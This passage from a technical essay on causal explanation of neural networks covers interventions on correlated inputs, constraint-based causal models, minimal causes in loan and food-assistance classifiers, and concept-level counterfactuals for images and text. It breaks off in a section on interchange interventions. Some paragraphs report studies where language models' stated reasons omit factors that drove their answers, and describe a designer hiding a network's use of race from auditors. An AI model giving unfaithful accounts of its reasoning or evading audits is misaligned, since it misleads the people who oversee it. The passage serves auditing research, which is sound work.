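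Constraints also affect what we should hold fixed. Philosophers have argued that mental states cause nothing, because once we hold the state of the brain fixed, a mental state makes no further difference. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. By the same reasoning, BMI may have effects even though it can't vary once we fix height and weight.

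### Grouping inputs and moving them together

Baron suggests two ways to handle inputs that depend on one another. One is to put them in the same PW-variable. This loses no information for a one-hot code, because a single variable with the values "owner", "renter" and "other" contains the same information about a person as the three entries.

Correlation is not a reason to group inputs, although Baron's claim about statistical independence would require us to group correlated ones. Grouping would then do more harm. Marriage would have to share a variable with income and savings, which would make it part of a cause. We would not be allowed to run the separate test that shows the network ignores it. Baron accepts that if all the inputs depend on one another, a single variable has to represent them all. Since most features of people are correlated to some extent, this would usually happen. Every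 input would then be part of a cause, and the list of causes would be useless to an auditor.

The other suggestion is a "fat-handed" intervention, which changes several PW-variables at once. Suppose a clinic's network receives a patient's height, weight and BMI, and flags the patient for a check-up if

weight / 4 + BMI ≥ 50

| Entries changed | Height | Weight | BMI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
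| None | 1.60 | 64 | 25 | 41 |
| Weight only | 1.60 | 80 | 25 | 45 |
| BMI only | 1.60 | 64 | 31.25 | 47.25 |
| Weight and BMI | 1.60 | 80 | 31.25 | 51.25 |

Only the first and last rows describe possible patients. If this patient gained 16 kg, the network would flag them, although changing the weight or BMI entry alone isn't enough. A fat-handed intervention changes both entries at once, going straight from the first row to the last. However, as Baron notes, Woodward's definition doesn't clearly allow us to identify causes this way. An intervention on weight is supposed to affect the output only through weight, but this one also affects it through BMI. From the last row alone, we can't tell whether the weight entry, the BMI entry or both made the difference.

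Baron therefore prefers grouping. But the computer runs the same test either way, with 80 and 31.25 as the new entries. Treating the pair as one variable satisfies the definition but tells us no more about which entry mattered. The group must also include height, because height can't change while weight and BMI both stay fixed, so we can no longer ask about height and weight separately.

It would be better to give this network one PW-variable for the patient's height and another for their weight, and to calculate the BMI entry from both. Baron's procedure doesn't permit this because the BMI entry would depend on two PW-variables. But height and weight can be fixed independently, so Woodward's definition applies. With height fixed, a weight of 80 kg leads to a flag, so the patient's weight is a direct cause of the output relative to that variable set.

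### Adding constraints to the model

We can also keep all the variables and write the constraints into the model. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds a set of allowed combinations of values to the usual variables and equations. To work out the effect of an intervention, we replace the equation for the chosen variable as before, then find the allowed combinations that satisfy all the equations. A claim about the result holds if it is true in every such combination.

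In one of their examples, a patient gets heatstroke if the temperature is at least 40 °C, and it is now 35 °C. The model has variables for the temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, with the constraint F = 1.8C + 32. Setting Celsius to 40 changes Fahrenheit to 104 and the patient gets heatstroke, as expected. Setting Fahrenheit to 104 does not work, because the equation for Celsius still sets it to 35 and the constraint rules out that combination.

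Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraints limit its value. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, Celsius has to be 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

The choice of what to disconnect makes an ambiguous intervention precise. Take the person with 150 of LDL, 50 of HDL and a risk score of 2 × LDL − HDL = 250, and lower their total cholesterol from 200 to 180:

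- If we disconnect only LDL, it falls to 130 and the risk score falls to 210.
- If we disconnect only HDL, it falls to 30 and the risk score rises to 270.
- If we disconnect both, any mix that adds up to 180 is a solution, so the intervention is ambiguous.

The two readings of "a higher rent with everything else fixed" also become separate interventions. If we disconnect the family's total spending, the food budget stays the same and the total rises. If we disconnect the food budget, the total stays the same and the family spends less on food.

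Some constraints hold only under certain conditions. Supply may equal demand in a market, for example, but only while nobody fixes the price. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) develops models in which each constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. Beckers and colleagues point out that disconnection, which lets an analyst say how an intervention is carried out, has no equivalent in those models.

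If an intervention has no solution, then in the formalism of Beckers and colleagues every claim about its result is vacuously true. If Fahrenheit is set to 104 without disconnecting Celsius, for example, it is true both that the patient gets heatstroke and that they don't. A network still computes an output when it receives an impossible combination. For the patient with a weight of 64 kg and a BMI of 31.25, the clinic's network calculates a score of 47.25 and doesn't flag them. The constraint that rules out this combination belongs in a model of patients, but a model of the network alone has to leave it out.

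### Finding every cause when features affect one another

Strobel and colleagues combine a trained network with a structural causal model of its inputs and look for all the minimal causes of an output under Halpern's 2015 definition. In their main example, a network estimates the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. There are five yes/no features. High income and having a guarantor depend only on background factors. The other three follow these equations:

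- High expenses = high income ⊕ U₃
- Negative cashflow = (high expenses and not high income) ⊕ U₂
- Unsecured exposure = (negative cashflow and no guarantor) ⊕ U₄

The symbol ⊕ means that a background factor of 1 reverses the result of the rest of the equation. The example applicant has U₂ = 1, U₃ = 0 and U₄ = 1, with high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives this applicant a score of 0.66, which is high risk.

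This output has two minimal causes, high expenses and negative cashflow. Without the high expenses, the other features would stay the same and the score would drop to 0.41. Negative cashflow is a cause only if we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value. Otherwise, because U₄ reverses the rule for this applicant, removing the negative cashflow would create an unsecured exposure and keep the score above 0.5.

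We find the same two causes if we ignore the equations and change entries directly. For a second applicant, also rated high risk, the equations change which causes we find. This applicant has high expenses, an unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow.

| Method | Minimal causes for the second applicant |
|---|---|
| With the equations | income; expenses and exposure together |
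| Changing entries only | income and expenses together; income and exposure together; expenses and exposure together |

Income is a cause by itself when we use the equations, because U₃ = 1 means that a high income would bring this applicant's expenses down. When we only change entries, we have to change either the expenses entry or the exposure entry as well as the income entry. So an adviser who tells the applicant that a higher income would be enough is relying on the bank's model being right about how the applicant would spend the money.

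### Searching by bounds

A direct search has to consider three possibilities for each feature: it belongs to the cause, it stays at its actual value, or it follows its equation. With 28 features there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations. Strobel and colleagues avoid checking them one by one:

1. Choose a possible cause, starting with single features, and skip any set that contains a cause already found.
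2. Set its features to their opposite values and leave open whether each other feature stays fixed or follows its equation.
3. Calculate a lower and an upper bound for every feature, and from these a lower and an upper bound for the network's score.
4. If even the lower bound is at least 0.5, nothing in this group can change the outcome, so discard it. If the upper bound is below 0.5, the cause is confirmed.
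5. Otherwise, settle one of the open features both ways and repeat.

For the first applicant's income, the bounds start at 0.08 and 1.00. They fall on either side of 0.5, so they don't yet show whether income is a cause. After the search fixes the values of cashflow and expenses, the score stays at or above 0.5 in all four branches, so income isn't a cause. The paper proves that the method finds every minimal cause and reports nothing else.

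To test the method, the researchers generated causal models at random and trained networks on data from them. They ran nine tests at each model size and limited each test to three minutes. The method finished every test on models of up to 28 variables, taking a median of 34.5 seconds on the largest. Checking every combination took a median of 92 seconds at 20 variables, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new method, and never finished within the limit at 22 or more.

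Among the 115 tests that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. Some had none because only output changes of more than 0.3 counted, and sometimes no intervention produced one. These percentages describe randomly generated systems and may not carry over to real decisions, but they show how little a single cause can reveal about a complicated function. About four in ten of the causes contained more than eight variables.

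When the researchers removed the links between features and reran the method, it reported 59% more causes but found only a third of the correct ones. Most of the extra causes resembled the second applicant's "income and expenses together", in that changing the whole set flipped the output under the full model, but changing a smaller set would have been enough.

### The food-assistance study

Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials reinvestigate a small sample of cases each year to check for errors. The researchers trained a network to predict which cases contain errors, using government records on 43,771 households already receiving benefits. They then asked why the network flagged certain households for review.

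Ten of the network's 20 yes/no inputs were basic facts, such as whether the household had an elderly member or a low gross income. The researchers calculated the other ten from these, following federal regulations. For example, a household passes the gross income test if its gross income is low or if it has an elderly or disabled member.

The network was right about 62.8% of the households in the test data, and would have scored 60.3% by always giving the more common answer. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect their comparison, because they are comparing ways to explain a given network, not testing how well it predicts.

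The households the network flagged had only 11 distinct profiles. The researchers searched for causes with the regulations in the model, then treated all 20 inputs as independent and searched again. The median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and one profile had 475. Of the 1,118 causes the second search found, 14.9% were "spurious", meaning that the change no longer flipped the prediction once the ten calculated inputs were updated to match.

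Suppose that changing the "elderly member" entry from 0 to 1 clears the flag, but that changing the "elderly or disabled member" entry as well brings it back. The first change is spurious by this test, because every household with an elderly member has an elderly or disabled member. It would be wrong to tell the family that having no elderly member caused the flag. But the network accepts the contradictory entries, and its output changes. The claim "changing this entry alone clears the flag" is therefore true of the network, and false only of households or of a computer system that always calculates the second entry from the first.

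The test is also stricter than Strobel and colleagues' definition of a cause, which lets an analyst hold other features at their actual values. Negative cashflow counted as a cause for the first loan applicant only because they held unsecured exposure fixed. If they had let it update, as in the food-assistance test, they would have had to call that cause spurious. Any set of entries that flips the output while the rest are held fixed is an actual cause under their definition or contains one. So the 14.9% is best read as the share of reported causes that would not work as changes to a real household.

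Another difficulty is that the regulations supply definitions rather than causal processes. A household with an elderly member has an elderly or disabled member by definition, so the first fact doesn't cause the second. The study still writes these definitions as equations that interventions can override, so a reported cause may be the household's eligibility itself. The paper acknowledges that no caseworker could change eligibility without changing the facts behind it.

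The model also leaves out a constraint between two of the basic facts, which are whether a household's assets are at most $2,750 and whether they are at most $4,250. The first implies the second, but the model treats them as separate. With this constraint included, at most 768 of the network's 1,048,576 possible inputs can describe a household. A variable set containing only the basic facts, with the two asset facts replaced by a single three-valued variable, would come much closer to independent fixability.

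### What can an impossible input show?

If two inputs differ in one entry and give different outputs, the network's function depends on that entry, whether or not the inputs describe anyone. This can be worth knowing, but it may have nothing to do with how the network treats people. Here are three networks that score applicants by housing status, using the one-hot code from above:

| Network | Weights (owner, renter, other) | Constant | Owner | Renter | Other | All entries 0 |
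|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For every possible applicant, networks A, B and C give the same score. But if we change only an owner's first entry from 1 to 0, the score falls by 2 in A, by 1 in B and not at all in C. So the owner entry is a cause of the score in A and B but not in C. Comparing two possible applicants gives a more useful answer. An owner who became a renter would lose 1 point in all three networks.

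Training can't show which of these networks is right, because they fit any set of real applicants equally well. The same is true whenever a constraint excludes some inputs, because the network still returns an output for them, and the data don't determine what that output should be.

Networks do receive impossible inputs by mistake, however. If a software fault leaves all three housing entries at 0, network A gives the applicant 0 points and network C gives 2. Tests of how a system handles errors should therefore include impossible inputs, and a person whose record contains such an error may have good reason to contest the result.

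An input that has never occurred may still be possible. For example, two features may match in all of a bank's records only because of how one branch chose its customers, and the next applicant could be the first for whom they differ. The network's output for that combination is the decision this applicant would get. It is weak evidence about whether they would repay the loan, because the network was trained on nobody like them, but it shows which of the two features the network responds to.

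Tests on strange inputs can also make a network look fairer than it is. A dishonest designer could make it ignore race whenever the entries form an unusual combination, but use it otherwise. An auditor who changed only the race entry might often produce unusual combinations and find no effect. Comparing two inputs that both resemble real applicants makes this trick harder.

Comparing patients cannot isolate the effect of the BMI entry in the clinic's network, because no two patients have the same height and weight but different BMIs. Whether that entry mattered by itself is a question for the engineers who maintain the network. A patient who wants to know what would have changed their result needs to know how their weight affected it.

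## What are the variables when the input is an image or a text?

Each column in a table of loan applicants means the same thing for every applicant, so an analyst can ask what would have happened if the savings entry had been higher. The inputs to an image classifier have no fixed meaning, since the same pixel may show part of a beak in one photo and part of the sky in another.

### Why pixels and words make poor variables

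We can change a single pixel as easily as an entry in a table, but doing so rarely tells us much. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 numbers, and changing one of them will hardly ever change the label. Even if it does, knowing that one pixel was too blue doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do with another photo.

Grouping inputs worked for the loan network, where income and savings mattered only together, but it works less well for images. A PW-variable made of all the pixels that show the beak in one photo won't fit the next photo, where the beak is somewhere else. The shape of a wing and the pattern on it also can't be separate variables, because they occupy the same pixels and Baron's procedure allows each input to belong to only one variable. Putting every pixel into a single group avoids both problems, but then we learn only that a different image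 could have received a different label.

The same difficulty arises with text. "Could you send me the file?" and "Send me the file, please" are both polite, but no particular word in a fixed position makes them polite. A rude message can also contain "please."

We therefore need concept variables, whose values depend on the input as a whole. A concept variable is a function h of the entire input x, such as h(x) = 1 if the message is polite and 0 if it isn't. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt point out in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) that this function doesn't describe a causal process. Pixels make up the features of an image, just as atoms make up a table, so adding a beak to a photo requires changing some of its pixels. A set of variables that contained both the pixels and the beak would therefore fail the requirement of independent fixability.

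### Sorting images by their effects

Chalupka and his co-authors define the causal variable in an image without starting from a list of concepts. They take some behaviour T, such as whether a person presses a button, and sort all possible images by their effect on it. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

where man(I = i) means replacing the image with i and leaving the rest of the world alone. The *visual cause* of the behaviour is the variable that records which class an image belongs to.

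Suppose a screen shows two squares, each black or white, so there are four possible images. A person watching the screen presses a button with probability 0.2, plus 0.4 if the squares have different colours, plus 0.3 if a tone is sounding. The tone sounds half the time, and the equipment makes the left square black when the tone sounds and white otherwise. The right square is black or white at random.

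| Left, right | Probability of pressing when the image appears normally | Probability when an experimenter puts the image on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| White, white | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| White, black | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Black, white | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Black, black | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The experimenter's choice of image doesn't affect the tone, so each figure in the last column is an average over trials with and without the tone. The images fall into two causal classes, and the visual cause is whether the squares differ in colour. Neither square corresponds to this variable. Turning the left square black raises the probability by 0.4 if the right square is white and lowers it by 0.4 if the right square is black.

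The colour of the left square still helps to predict the behaviour. People press the button 70% of the time when it is black and 40% of the time when it is white, because a black left square means that the tone is sounding. Chalupka and colleagues call this kind of feature a spurious correlate. To intervene on the visual cause, they change the image's causal class but keep the spurious correlate the same. For example, if both squares were white, we would turn the right one black. Such an intervention has a definite effect on the behaviour, unlike setting someone's total cholesterol, because all the images in a class have the same effect by definition.

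Nobody could test every possible photo this way. But the paper proves that, apart from rare coincidences, images that predict the same probability of the behaviour also have the same effect on it, so testing one image from each such group is enough. In our example, a coincidence would occur if a difference in colour added 0.3 instead of 0.4. "White, black" and "black, black" would then both predict a probability of 0.5, although their effects would be 0.65 and 0.35.

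The researchers tried the method on simulated images in which a horizontal bar, at any height, made a behaviour more likely, while a vertical bar was only correlated with it. They trained a network to switch the behaviour on or off with small changes to an image. At first, almost 40% of its changes failed, but only about 6% did after twenty rounds of trying changes and learning the results. It had learned to add and remove horizontal bars and to ignore the vertical ones.

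Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that this definition is less useful for explaining a classifier. A classifier's output depends only on the pixels, so there is no equivalent of the tone, and the images that go with a label are the images that produce it. The visual cause of the label "oriole" is therefore whether the network labels the image "oriole". To explain the label, we have to get the concepts from somewhere else.

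### Which labelled features affect the output?

Sani and his co-authors use features that people have already labelled, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They record these features and the network's prediction for many images, then apply a causal discovery algorithm, which infers causal arrows from the pattern of statistical dependence among variables. They tell the algorithm in advance only that the prediction can't cause the features. It can reach three conclusions about a feature connected to the prediction:

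- The feature is a cause of the prediction.
- The two are related only because they share a cause that isn't among the variables.
- The feature may be a cause, but the data can't rule out a shared cause.

They need the second and third possibilities because a list of features is almost never complete. In a simulation, they generated 5,000 images containing combinations of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made the target label more likely. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. A network trained on the pixels labelled 81% of new images correctly.

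The researchers then left circles off the list of features. Rectangles were correlated with the network's predictions because images with rectangles often had circles too. But the algorithm ruled out rectangles as a cause of the predictions and identified vertical bars as a possible cause.

The algorithm could rule out rectangles as a cause of the prediction because horizontal bars make rectangles more likely. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars should be correlated with it, even among images that are alike in whether they have a vertical bar. They aren't, so something else must connect rectangles to the prediction. This reasoning assumes that no effects cancel out exactly, and it depends on having the right features. If horizontal bars had also been missing from the list, the algorithm could only have identified rectangles as a possible cause.

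The missing cause in this example, the circle, is part of the image. Anything that affects such a network must be part of the image, because the network receives only pixels. So if the algorithm finds a shared cause outside the list, the analyst knows to look for another property of the images.

Sani and colleagues also tested two networks trained on real images. One sorted 3,538 photos of birds into nine groups and correctly classified 86.6% of the photos in its test set. The researchers combined 312 yes/no labels into 26 features and repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples of the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most consistently as causes or possible causes. SHAP and another scoring method, LIME, mostly highlighted the bird, without showing whether the shape or the pattern of its wing mattered.

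The other network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and classified 74.6% of its test images correctly. Of seven findings from radiologists' reports, the most consistent possible causes of its predictions were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs, and infiltration (a substance denser than air in the lung tissue). The researchers found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia. But the data contained only 239 images, and the researchers had chosen X-rays with no reported findings for the half without pneumonia. Every finding in the data therefore came from a pneumonia patient. A network that identified these patients by something irrelevant, such as the type of scanner, would also make predictions correlated with the findings.

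The most direct way to check what an image's label depends on is to edit the image. Sani and colleagues describe a photo of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which Google's image-labelling service labelled "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This shows that the label depended on the recoloured pixels. It is weaker evidence that the label depended on skin colour, because the edit may also have changed the contrast between the hand and the object.

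### Rewriting a text to change one concept

Texts are easier to edit realistically than X-rays. A researcher can ask a language model to make a letter more polite and change nothing else, then give both versions to the model under test, but it is hard to change only the politeness.

Part of this problem would remain even with a perfect editor. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that changing a variable in a prompt always changes the wording too. One can make a patient female by writing "patient gender: female" or by changing the pronouns, and if the model responds differently to these two versions, the patient's gender has no single effect on its output. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of changing a job applicant's gender, including pronouns, first names and phrases such as "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to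 5.1 percentage points, depending on the version. Some of that spread may be due to chance, but an auditor who tried only one version would have reported a single figure as the effect of gender.

Language models also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses and are used to train it. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant, or the reverse. GPT-4o corrected the typos as well. One review went through these stages:

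| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because GPT-4o corrected the typos in both. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from one rewrite became less accurate as they added more.

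Reber and colleagues prove that this correction works on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the concept. The first assumption seems doubtful for many interesting concepts. If making a response more helpful usually makes it longer, and making it less helpful makes it shorter, the effect of length won't cancel out.

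A property of a text, such as optimism, often comes with others, such as positive emotion, and it isn't always clear that we should separate them. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes a property's natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, from its isolated effect, which does not. The paper studies natural effects because optimism without positive emotion is rare and hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead averages the effect of one property over all possible variations in the rest of the text. This requires a good description of the rest of the text, and omitting something important from it biases the result. The natural effect may be enough for someone deciding how to write an application, but an auditor who suspects that a model rewards optimism itself needs the isolated effect.

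A rewrite also has to change the property in a way that the model under test detects. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property that a writer uses from the one that a reader perceives. If GPT-4o makes a letter more polite and its score doesn't change, politeness may not affect the scoring model's output, or the model may not have detected the added politeness.

### Letting other concepts change

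An editor who changes only the gender in a CV leaves the applicant's education and experience unchanged. But if gender affects people's education and careers, this applicant's education and experience might have been different too. Deciding whether to change them along with gender is similar to deciding whether to let the bank balance rise with the salary or raise the salary entry alone.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built test data in which they could calculate the second kind of change exactly. They wrote structural causal models for screening CVs, detecting diseases and predicting workplace violence. GPT-4o turned each set of values into a text, following a template and a description of an imaginary author. To change a concept, the researchers set it to a new value, recalculated everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write a new text from the same template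 and author description. They then tested how well various methods estimated the resulting change in a model's prediction.

Asking a language model to edit the original text did badly, with an average error of 0.55 over three datasets and five models, where 0 is perfect. The best method, which searched for an existing text that was similar but had the other value of the concept, had an error of 0.34. In earlier tests, edits by language models had done better than this kind of matching, but people had written the correct answers in those tests by editing short restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, but not necessarily at working out what else would have changed along with the concept.

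Edited texts could still be useful for an audit despite these results. The instructions for the editing method reported here allowed a concept's effects to change too, which made the task harder because it required guessing how an invented world worked. An auditor doesn't need to guess this to test whether a model responds to gender when everything else in the CV stays the same.

### When a change of price changes more than the price

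Changing only one number in a prompt can change how the model fills in the rest of the situation. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer who sees a product in a grocery store. They used 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the usual price, and collected 50 answers for each combination.

In separate prompts, they asked the model to fill in facts that the description left out. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase of the product and for a competing product, and more days before the product expired. These answers make sense for someone who only observes a high price, since prices often rise together. But an experiment on price is supposed to keep these other facts the same.

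The researchers also surveyed 1,000 people about the same products and found, as expected, that people were less willing to buy at higher prices. In the model's answers, willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, even excluding a price of zero. The model's shifting assumptions are a plausible reason, but because the prompts were separate, we can't tell whether it made the same assumptions when answering whether to buy.

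Gui and Toubia say that the prompt is ambiguous because it can be read as a question about what a customer would do if someone *set* the price to $5 or if the price *happened to be* $5. The first reading corresponds to P(purchase | do(price = 5)) and the second to P(purchase | price = 5). These can differ, and when they do, a model that gives the same response to the same words can't be right about both.

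Adding the missing facts to the prompt can make the model give them too much weight. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise didn't. In another test, as the number of facts about each customer gradually rose from 14 to 30, the model's predictions became more accurate at first and then less accurate.

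Explaining the experiment worked better. When the prompt said that the price was drawn at random, the average error in GPT-4o mini's purchase probabilities fell from 0.532 to 0.397. After further training on the survey answers, the average error was 0.134 when the explanation was left out of both training and testing, and 0.113 when it was included in both. However, the prompt with the explanation also gave the model the role of an expert in predicting customer behaviour instead of a customer, so part of the improvement may come from the new role.

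The stated price caused the change in the model's answers, because nothing else in the prompt changed. If the model inferred a different past price, that inference was part of how the stated price affected its output. The inference is a problem only for someone who wants to use the output to learn about real customers.

### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Language models can also explain their own answers, and we can use concept variables to check these explanations. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

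To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They collected 50 answers to each version and measured the effect of a change by how far it shifted the distribution of answers:

effect = Σ P_new(y) × ln[P_new(y) / P_old(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and the result is zero if the distribution stays the same. For the nursing question, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them. The researchers then calculated how often the model's explanations implied that each concept had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the effect across concepts, so a model scores 1 if its explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

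| | Questions about social stereotypes | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the models with confidence, so the individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers but never appeared in its explanations. What the men were doing had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in every explanation. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, on the grounds that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety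 training had taught the model to avoid judging people by social group, and that its explanations left this out.

The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, and the paper acknowledges that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Suppose a medical question includes both a patient's fever and a temperature of 39.5 °C. Removing only one of these facts leaves the model with the same information, so neither seems to matter. We have to change both together, as with low income and low savings in the loan network, but here each combination needs a new rewrite that someone has to check.

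### What if the list leaves out the concept that matters?

The main objection to all these methods is that the model may use a concept that nobody thought to list. Baron's list of causes could end with "there were no other causes" because a table has a limited number of columns. But one could define any number of concepts on a text, and many of those a network uses may have no name.

One approach is to have the model propose the variables. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had three language models classify texts and then propose concepts that distinguished the classes. Each model rewrote the texts repeatedly, changing one concept at a time, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that altered more than one or two other concepts. They then ran a causal discovery algorithm on the results. All three models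 proposed concepts that matched the known symptoms from which a set of patient descriptions had been generated, but they proposed different concepts for film reviews.

The researchers tested the resulting graphs by using the concepts with arrows into the prediction to guess what the model would predict. For Gemini 2 Flash, they guessed correctly 67% of the time for three diseases and 80% of the time for positive and negative reviews, compared with averages of 61% and 77% for other sets of concepts. These small differences provide only modest support for the arrows. Low accuracy may also mean that the list of concepts is missing something, or that the method of guessing is too simple.

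However, a model's own list of concepts is hard to trust, because the explanations in Matton's study often left out concepts that had large effects. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also used the same model to propose the concepts, label the texts and judge the rewrites. They checked only the listed concepts for unwanted changes, so a rewrite could alter an unlisted one without anyone noticing.

Arcuschin and his co-authors give a better answer. They had a separate language model read 30 applications for each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) and suggest concepts that might affect the decision, without seeing the decisions. For each concept, the model wrote one version of an application that made the concept more prominent and another that removed it. The researchers discarded 42% of the concepts because the rewrites changed too much else. They then tested the remaining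 concepts on seven models, using hundreds or thousands of applications, and looked for concepts that changed decisions but rarely appeared in the models' stated reasons.

This revealed several factors that earlier researchers had not looked for. Signs of good English raised loan approval rates by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points in three models, and a formal tone raised them by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two. One model's interview rate was 4 points higher for applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

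To see how much the method missed, Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain concepts. The method detected 85% of these hidden biases. That figure excludes concepts the method would never have suggested, and they acknowledge that such concepts go untested. The method's statistical test compares how often a concept turns a rejection into an approval with how often it does the reverse, so it would also miss a concept that helped and harmed equal numbers of applicants.

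An incomplete list matters more for some claims than for others. If a rewrite changes only the tone of an application and the decision changes, then tone affected the decision, whatever else the model uses. An applicant who suspects that a particular concept affected the decision can have it tested in the same way, because the method accepts suggestions from people as well as from a language model. Methods that infer causes from correlations among labelled features are more vulnerable, since a missing feature can change their results for the other features.

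## Can causal variables be matched to states inside the network?

Rewriting an application in a different tone can show that the tone affected the network's decision, but not how the network processed the tone. Someone with access to the network can read and change its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output.

### The network as a causal model

A network's computation is already a structural causal model. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small one as:

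- H₁ = f₁(X)
- H₂ = f₂(H₁)
- Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are lists of activations, and Y is the output. Unlike scientists studying most other systems, we know every equation, we know there are no hidden common causes, and we can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network from there.

But this causal model is as big as the network, and its variables mean very little to us. Each one is the activation of a single unit, or neuron. Neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept is often spread over many of them. So we tend to learn about as little from changing one neuron's activation as from changing one pixel.

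### Matching a small model to a large one

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a small causal model with meaningful variables, such as an algorithm we suspect the network has learned, correctly simplifies the network. An alignment map connects the two. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the network's variables into groups, one for each PW-variable in the small model and one for leftovers. The alignment also includes a function for each PW-variable's group that converts the group's activations into a value of that variable.

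*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives two conditions for matching a network's states to the variables of a small causal model. First, the values we read off the activations must be the ones the causal model would calculate. Second, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. Every network meets these conditions as an abstraction of itself, but that match is not very useful.

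To test the second condition, researchers use interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Take the activations that stand for one PW-variable in the source run, copy them into the base run, and let the network finish.
3. Give the same PW-variable in the small model the value it has for the source, keep the base input, and work out the output.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

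Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model agree. Copying an activation also makes the intervention unambiguous. If many different activations could stand for "true", setting the variable to "true" wouldn't specify which one to use, but copying uses one that the network produced.

### Two neurons that compute "and"

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a tiny network. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

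- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. The small model has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output that is true if both are 1.

The obvious alignment matches V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the small model, taking V₁ from the source changes it to 1, V₂ is still 1, and the output is "true". The network disagrees:

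| | h₁ | h₂ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
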